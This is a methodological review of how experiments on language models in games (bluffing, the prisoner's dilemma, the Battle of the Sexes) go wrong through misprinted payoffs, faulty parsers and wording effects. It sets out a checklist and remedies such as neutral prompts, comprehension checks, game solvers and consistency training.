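This reversed one of the main findings. The first release reported that the models' average bluff rate fell from 0.52 in the first two rounds to 0.353 in the last two, "within 4%" of equilibrium, and presented this as evidence that models adjust their beliefs during play. With the equilibrium at 2/3, the same averages move away from it, and the gap grows from about 0.15 to 0.31. The averages are also doubtful because almost a third of the low-value decisions came from Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, whose moves were mostly invented.

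Even with the correct target, a matching average can be mistaken for equilibrium play. Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 bluffed in 63 to 73 percent of low-value rounds, close to the equilibrium rate of 2/3. But the exact equilibrium reaches that rate by always bluffing with two of the three low values and never with the other. Haiku bluffed in 50 percent of rounds with a value of 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, which does not fit that pattern. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's test on held-out games, a single bluff rate fitted to each model predicted play at least as well as any of the game-theoretic accounts.

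Faulty items are common in published tests, even those that experts have reviewed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 5 percent needed correction.

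One message in the games also told players the wrong scoring rule. A model that followed that message may have played sensibly under the stated rule and still scored poorly. Better scoring cannot fix this, because nobody knows how the model would have played with a correct message.

### The framing result that reversed

Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared three wordings of one game, Strategic Claim. The original referred to claims and challenges, the formal one referred to reports and a "verification threshold", and the minimal one gave only the payoffs. Each model played 10 games against a copy of itself under each wording.

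| Model | Wording | Bluff rate, first release | Bluff rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Original | 0.59 | about 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku | Formal | 0 | about 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 0 | about 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Formal | 0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | 0 | 0.65 |

The first release concluded that a game-like story triggers strategic behaviour and that models do not bluff at all without one. In the corrected data, removing the story makes no visible difference to Haiku and makes GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often. The error in the experiment had made Haiku look highly sensitive to wording and had hidden a real change in the opposite direction in GPT-4o-mini.

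The zeros were suspicious. Ten games of ten rounds with two players give 200 decisions, about 100 of them with a low value. Haiku bluffed in 59 percent of these low-value decisions with the original wording, so it would be remarkable if it never bluffed with either new wording. A program that records the same move every time would produce exactly this pattern. The printed standard errors of 0.000 could not reveal such an error, because the usual formula gives zero whenever all the recorded outcomes are the same.

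Ten games are enough to show that GPT-4o-mini's behaviour changed. If the 100 or so decisions were independent, a rate of 0.59 would have a standard error of about 0.05. If each game counts as only one observation, which is the most conservative assumption, the standard error rises to about 0.16. Even then, GPT-4o-mini's increase from 0.08 to 0.65 is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

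Ten games are too few to establish that Haiku is insensitive to wording. The 95 percent margin on the difference between two of its rates is about 14 percentage points if all decisions are independent and about 43 under the most pessimistic assumption, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The first release includes another ten games between copies of Haiku, played at the standard temperature to study temperature rather than wording. Their bluff rate was 0.55 instead of 0.59, which hints at how noisy these rates are.

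The design also can't show why GPT-4o-mini's answers changed. The formal prompt altered the vocabulary and the description of the rules together, and there was only one prompt of each kind.

### A checklist

These checks would have caught most of the faults in the first release, and most of them cost little.

1. Store the payoffs in one data object, and have the program generate the prose, the table and the answer key from it. Generate the payoff table in the published paper from the same object. A mistyped number will still be wrong, but the model and the answer key will at least have the same game.

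2. Solve the game as printed. Someone other than the programmer should copy the payoffs from a finished prompt, work out the best responses and compare them with the answer key. For a proposed equilibrium, look for a player who could gain by switching, such as the player with a value of 1 who claims 4.

3. Read finished prompts, with every blank filled in, from an early and a late round of each version. Include messages that appear only after certain moves. A sample prompt in the first release lists three rounds in which the opponent scored −4, 3 and 3, then gives the opponent's total as 5 instead of 2. Reading the prompts in every language would also have exposed the conflicting goals in Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese versions.

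4. Keep every raw reply, together with the exact prompt, the model version, the number of tokens and the reason generation stopped. A reply that stopped at the limit may contain a readable option without being finished. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats every reply that reaches its limit as unfinished because its records cannot distinguish the two cases. Raw replies also matter because models disappear. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had collected their data.

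5. Count invalid replies separately for each model and version, and never let the parser substitute a move. Before the experiment, give the parser an empty reply, a reply cut off in the middle and one that names both options. If it returns an action for any of these, it needs fixing. Afterwards, check that the number of decisions is what the design should have produced. One analysis in the first release used 175 decisions for Kimi K2, although a complete record had at least 800.

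6. After any correction, rerun whatever the fault affected and publish the old and new results together. If only the answer key was wrong, rescoring the saved replies is enough, and if the parser misread complete replies, it can read them again. Empty replies and false messages require new games. Check comparisons that used the old figures too. The first release compared Kimi K2 with its successor, K2.5, and reported a change in strategic skill. K2.5 had no empty replies, so the comparison was between a model's real moves and a parser's invented ones, and the corrected release no longer treats the difference as a change in ability.

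## Making answers less sensitive

Even an experiment without faults may find that a model's choices depend on the wording. A good remedy makes the model less responsive to changes that leave the game the same, without making it less responsive to errors that change the game. Remedies range from a few minutes of editing to retraining the model.

### Plainer prompts

The easiest remedy is to remove the words that prompt a remembered answer. Ong recommends neutral, symbolic task descriptions because both models mostly followed the flipped payoffs once the options were called X and Y. GPT-4o still recognised the kind of game it was playing. In one reply to the flipped version, it described choosing Y as a test of cooperation. Ong sees this as a trace of the old presumption, but Y is the cooperative option in that matrix. The neutral labels stopped the model from relying on the word "cooperate",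 but it still tended to cooperate first.

A model can prefer one neutral label over another, as Qwen3.8 prefers F over J, so the experimenter should swap the letters in half of the versions. Neutral labels also don't help a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves in a particular story.

The wording of the payoffs matters too. Akata and colleagues described each outcome in one sentence that states how many points "you" win and how many "the other player" wins. With this wording, the reader does not need to know that Row's payoff comes first in a matrix cell, and the word "win" shows that higher numbers are better. A prompt about fines or prison terms should say that lower numbers are better.

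A prompt should state each player's payoff for each outcome only once, because a sentence and a table that both give it may disagree. But such a disagreement might also reveal an error, so the experimenter should keep a second copy of the payoffs outside the prompt and have a program compare the two.

Editing each version by hand can also introduce small differences. As printed, Ong's standard prompts about prisoners have "detects" in one place where the flipped prompts have "defects". This probably did no harm, but generating both versions from one template would have prevented it.

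Some general evidence suggests that precise prompts make answers more stable. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examined 132,000 prompt variants and found that output varied less when prompts used specialist terms and explicit instructions. Its automatic prompt rewriter reduced the variance in performance on code generation by up to 40.7 percent. In game prompts, however, using specialist terms can backfire. In Ong's experiment, prompts with the term "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" got perfectly stable answers that ignored the payoffs. Prompt writers who have made answers more stable should therefore check that the answers still change when the payoffs do.

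### Letting the model report a flaw

Another easy change is to add an answer option for faulty problems. In their main test on engineering problems, Yang and Wang offered only two statuses, "solved" and "cannot solve". Neither described a model that had spotted a flaw and solved a corrected problem. In a later test, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason, but did not tell the models to check for flaws.

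The next table compares the two formats, with the ordinary one first. Each model had 30 pairs of valid and flawed problems, except Claude Sonnet 5, which had 16 usable pairs because of a usage limit.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Valid problems rejected | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12, then 30 | 28, then 30 | 0, then 0 | 12, then 30 |
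| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9, then 30 | 24, then 19 | 0, then 2 | 8, then 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27, then 30 | 29, then 25 | 1, then 0 | 26, then 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0, then 15 | 11, then 7 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 7 |

Rejections rose significantly in every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. The new field may have prompted the models to check for flaws as well as report them. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, but it now rejected all 30 flawed problems.

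Three models solved fewer valid problems with the new field. Wrongly rejecting valid problems explains only part of this drop, since Opus 4.8 solved five fewer problems but wrongly rejected only two. Each model's drop is too small to be reliable on its own. Even if Opus 4.8 lost five problems and gained none, an exact test would give p ≈ 0.06. The evidence that the field increases rejections is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces the number of problems solved.

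An instruction to check the problem seems to work about as well as the field. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems in total with the ordinary prompt, 43 with the instruction alone, 43 with the field alone and 44 with both. Yang and Wang ran these conditions at different times, so the comparison is rough. Using both can make a model that already detects flaws less accurate. GPT-5.5 rejected all nine flawed problems even with the ordinary prompt. With both additions it still did, but it also rejected two valid problems, and the number of pairs it got completely right fell from seven to four.

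A game prompt could have a similar field for conflicting statements. The field adds only a few tokens, but it cannot catch a misprint that leaves the game consistent. Yang and Wang tested only mechanics problems, so an experimenter should measure the field's effect on both consistent and contradictory game prompts before relying on it.

### Predicting the other player's move

A prompt can also ask the model to predict the other player's move before it chooses its own. Akata and colleagues call this social chain-of-thought and tested it in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise, both get nothing. People often take turns getting their preferred option.

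GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds against a program that alternated between the options, so it matched the program in only five. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked it only to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When they asked it to predict and then choose, it alternated from round 5 and matched the program in eight rounds.

GPT-4 was player 1 in the match that produced that result. The paper also tested GPT-4 as player 2, and there the prediction step lowered the number of matching rounds from five to three. The benefit may therefore depend on details such as whose preferred option comes first, and a ten-round match is weak evidence in either direction.

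The evidence from games with people is stronger. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, who each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. One group played against ordinary GPT-4, and the other played against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the group playing against GPT-4 with the prediction step scored 0.74 points more on average (95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.15) and matched the model's choice more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference in score was 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51), which is compatible with no effect, although mutual cooperation became slightly more common.

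Game theory offers a reason for the difference. In the Battle of the Sexes, where Fan and colleagues saw GPT-4 improve so much after it predicted its opponent's move, a player's best choice depends entirely on what the other player does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a prediction doesn't help, because defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does.

A model may still fail to use a correct prediction. In the study by Fan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 predicted the opponent's move almost perfectly. It then chose correctly in 60 to 65 percent of runs when its two options had the same average payoff, but in only 25 to 35 percent when the wrong option had the higher average. It seems to have averaged over both opponent moves, including the one it had just ruled out. GPT-4 more often changed its prediction after getting it right.

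Fan and colleagues suggest turning the model's prediction of the opponent's move into a given fact. A program could ask for the prediction in one prompt and state it as fact in the next. Fan and colleagues did not test this two-prompt procedure, but both models did much better when the prompt stated the opponent's move. The procedure requires a second call and gives the model no chance to correct a wrong prediction.

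The prediction step also makes the model read the other player's payoffs, so a misprint in them may mislead it even when it has a dominant action. Neither study measured whether predicting first makes answers vary less between wordings, so the evidence supports it as an aid to reasoning but only indirectly as a way to reduce sensitivity.

### Comprehension questions

Before interpreting a model's choice, an experimenter can check whether the model has read the game correctly. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) did this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma by replacing the request for a move with questions. These covered the rules (such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round, or the payoff for a given pair of actions), the history (such as what a player did in round 5) and the current state (such as a player's total score).

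They asked these questions in every round of three games and revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered them well. The final prompt also worked for the other two models, and accuracy on most questions was between 80 and 100 percent. One helpful revision was to print the running counts of actions and points, so that Llama 2 no longer had to add them up. Two versions of "think step by step" did not help.

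Information added to a prompt also needs checking. The sample prompt in Fontana and colleagues' paper lists rounds 2 to 6 and presents each player's points from those rounds as what they collected "in total". This leaves out round 1, even though every outcome of this game gives points to at least one player.

Fontana and colleagues used the questions to improve the prompt and did not ask them before each move in the main experiment. Their results therefore show that questions can reveal a confusing prompt, but not that answering them makes a model's choices more consistent. Correct answers also do not guarantee sensible play. GPT-3.5 did well on the questions but cooperated in about a fifth of rounds against an opponent that always defected, each time getting 0 points instead of 1.

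For a game with two players and two actions, the full check is short. The model writes out the eight payoffs, then identifies which action gives each player the higher payoff against each of the other player's actions. A program can mark all twelve answers. GPT-4o's version of Ong's flipped matrix would have failed this check because two cells had the wrong payoffs.

Checking the model's answers against a stored matrix of the *intended* payoffs also catches the prompt writer's mistakes. If the model copies a misprint, its answer won't match the stored matrix, and a person can then look at the prompt to see whether the model or the writer made the error. This works only if the matrix and the prompt were prepared independently, because a program that generates both from the same mistyped file will put the same error in each.

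The check uses about a hundred tokens for each reply. If it is in the same conversation as the choice, it can affect that choice, so every version should include it. An experimenter who discards runs that fail the check should count them separately for each wording, as with invalid replies.

### Averaging and voting

An experimenter can also combine replies to several versions of a prompt. Averaging them is a reasonable way to describe a model, but it hides the differences between versions and doesn't change how the model responds to any one prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to withstand rewording, notes that several recent studies recommend reporting performance as a range across prompt versions, which keeps those differences visible.

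Taking a majority vote over repeated replies to one version of a prompt can make answers more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Suppose a model cooperates in 60 percent of replies to one version and 40 percent of replies to another. If the final answer is the majority of 15 replies, the model will cooperate 79 percent of the time with the first version and 21 percent with the second. The vote reduces sampling noise, but it widens the difference between versions from 20 percentage points to about 57.

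Voting across versions of a prompt works better when their errors are independent. If the model is right 80 percent of the time on each of three versions and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But errors due to wording often have a common cause. All of Ong's prompts that named the game produced the same answer, so a vote among them would have been unanimous and no more sensitive to the payoffs than a single prompt.

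A vote can also depend on which versions the experimenter writes. Suppose a model always takes the first option, and four of the seven versions list "cooperate" first. Cooperation then wins by four votes to three only because more versions list it first. With equal numbers of each kind, the vote would be tied, which would at least reveal the problem. Experimenters should therefore report the vote count with any answer chosen this way. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of replies.

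### Handing the game to a solver

A more demanding remedy is to have the model translate the text into a formal game and leave the analysis to a program. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes such a system, called GameInterpreter. The model writes code that builds the game as a tree, in which each branch is a possible move and each end point has a payoff for every player. The game-theory software Gambit can then compute the Nash equilibria.

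The hardest part of the translation is representing what the players don't know. In a tree, one player's move has to come first, even if the players choose at the same time. The code must therefore group the second player's positions into an information set, which means the player can't tell which of them has been reached. If the model leaves this out in matching pennies, the second player sees the first player's coin and wins every time. Gambit would then correctly solve a different game from the one intended.

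Deng and colleagues found that models made such mistakes when given only examples. GameInterpreter therefore has the model identify the information sets before it writes the complete tree. If the code fails to run, the system sends the model the error message and prompts it to correct the code. With the full system, the best of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) solved all 18 of the researchers' own test games.

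A second test by Deng and colleagues addresses wording more directly. It used a set of games in which many different stories describe the same underlying matrix, taken from *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt and colleagues, 2024). The full system translated all of them correctly. The 2024 study covered 110 two-by-two games. If the test included all of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.7 percent, and possibly higher on longer or messier descriptions.

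Another risk is that the model will guess payoffs the description doesn't specify. Some of Mensfelt and colleagues' descriptions contained no numerical payoffs, and GPT-4o was mostly able to supply a suitable matrix anyway. That is useful if the description determines everything that matters, but a description of Chicken may leave out how bad the crash is, and the best choice depends on that. The translation should therefore mark every payoff as quoted from the text or inferred by the model.

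A solver also doesn't correct a misattributed payoff. The faulty prompt about Row and Column gave the 5 points to Column when only Row defected, and an accurate translation of that prompt reproduces the error in the matrix.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A solver finds a single equilibrium, in which Row cooperates with probability 2/3 and Column with probability 1/4. Row then expects 0.75 points and Column about 3.67. These figures are exact, but they describe a game the writer didn't intend. A model that ignored the payoffs and repeated the textbook advice would have answered "defect", which is correct for the intended game. Using a solver removes reasoning errors, but it also removes the chance that one of them will cancel out an error in the prompt.

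Returning error messages to the model cannot catch this mistake either, because code that assigns a payoff to the wrong player still runs without errors. A program can catch it by checking the payoffs against the prompt's description of the game. If the game is described as a prisoner's dilemma, the program can check that T > R > P > S holds for each player. The check fails for Row here because Row gets 0 for defecting alone and 3 for mutual cooperation. If the players are described as being in the same position, the program can swap them and check that the matrix stays the same.

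Building and checking the translation takes more work than editing a prompt. The solver also doesn't select among multiple equilibria. In a stag hunt, it lists mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mixed equilibrium, and someone still has to decide which to recommend. This method doesn't help researchers study how the model itself plays, because the solver computes the strategies.

### Training for consistency

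Changing the model is the most demanding remedy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training on instructions raises average performance but leaves much of the sensitivity in place. Larger models are not necessarily more consistent, either. The paper cites results for Llama-2-chat in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's best and worst prompts were still about 45 percentage points apart.

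Researchers have tried training models on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the main methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from different kinds of task. The simplest methods differed only in how they grouped the wordings into batches, the sets of examples that a model processes between updates. Using one wording per batch gave the most reliable improvement. For the smallest Llama model, the average score on the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 means the answer matches the expected text.

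Mixing all the wordings of an example in one batch worked less well, apparently because the wordings had conflicting effects on the model. For 57 to 64 percent of the model's parameters, at least two wordings would have changed the parameter in opposite directions.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a method called PPCL, which penalises a model directly for answering two wordings differently. It minimises

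λ₁ × (error on the original) + λ₂ × (error on the paraphrase) + λ₃ × JS,

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for the two wordings and the λs are weights. Another method, CoIN, pushes the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts together and those of similar-looking but different prompts apart.

Neither method reliably beat training on varied wordings, although each did best on one model by one measure. Both changed the quantity they targeted, but the effect largely disappeared on new tasks or outside the part of the text used in training. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. These results may not hold for much larger models, and the test tasks were mostly classification and short answers; none were games.

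Others train models directly for consistency through reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a higher reward. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for recommendations and uses attributes such as gender to test whether the information stays the same. It does not cover games either.

This kind of training can teach a model to ignore changes to a game's payoffs. The JS term in PPCL's formula is zero for any model that gives both prompts the same output, including one that answers "defect" to everything. Only the two error terms reward the model for using the payoffs, and they depend on correct answers in the training data. If a faulty paraphrase gives the 5 points to the wrong player but keeps the old answer, all three terms reward the model for ignoring the change. This could easily happen, since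 Mizrahi and colleagues found that machine-written paraphrases are not always faithful.

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues for training models to respond consistently when a change to the prompt preserves its meaning. But it notes that much of a model's usefulness comes from adapting to the user, so only some sets of prompts call for identical answers. Whoever prepares the training data has to decide which sets those are.

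A training set for games would therefore need to present each matrix in several wordings with the same correct answer, alongside a nearly identical prompt in which moving a payoff changes the answer. CoIN was designed to use contrasts of this kind. It separated equivalent prompts from merely similar ones very well when the correct answer was attached, but hardly at all when the model was given only the prompt, as it is when it has to choose.

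### A prompt before and after

The cheaper remedies fit into a single revision. Here is a prompt for a one-shot game.

> Play this prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs: cooperate/cooperate 3, 3; cooperate/defect 5, 0; defect/cooperate 0, 5; defect/defect 1, 1. Answer with one word.

The prompt leaves out which number is the model's payoff, whether higher numbers are better, and what the goal is. If the model's action and payoff both come first, a lone cooperator gets 5 and cooperating is dominant, which contradicts the name of the game. The writer has to correct that mistake, because rewording the prompt can't show which game was intended. If the 5 belongs to the lone defector, the revised prompt could read as follows.

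> You and another player each choose F or J once, at the same time and without communicating. Your only goal is to get as many points as you can for yourself.
>
> If you choose F and the other player chooses F, you get 3 points and the other player gets 3 points.
>
> If you choose F and the other player chooses J, you get 0 points and the other player gets 5 points.
>
> If you choose J and the other player chooses F, you get 5 points and the other player gets 0 points.
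>
> If you choose J and the other player chooses J, you get 1 point and the other player gets 1 point.
>
> First state which choice gives you more points if the other player chooses F, and which gives you more points if the other player chooses J. Then fill in these two fields.
>
> Conflict: "none", or the statements that disagree.
>
> Choice: F, J, or "depends" with the best choice under each reading.

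The two comparisons are a short comprehension check. J is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the prompt doesn't ask for a prediction of the other player's move. A prompt for a stag hunt or the Battle of the Sexes should ask for one.

The writer should then test the revised prompt in two ways. The first is to swap the letters F and J throughout the payoff sentences. The answer should change from J to F, because the same action now has the other name. The second is to restore the letters and swap the 5 and the 0 in both sentences where they occur. The answer should again change to F, this time because the game is different. If a model answers J in both tests, its answers are stable but don't depend on the payoffs.
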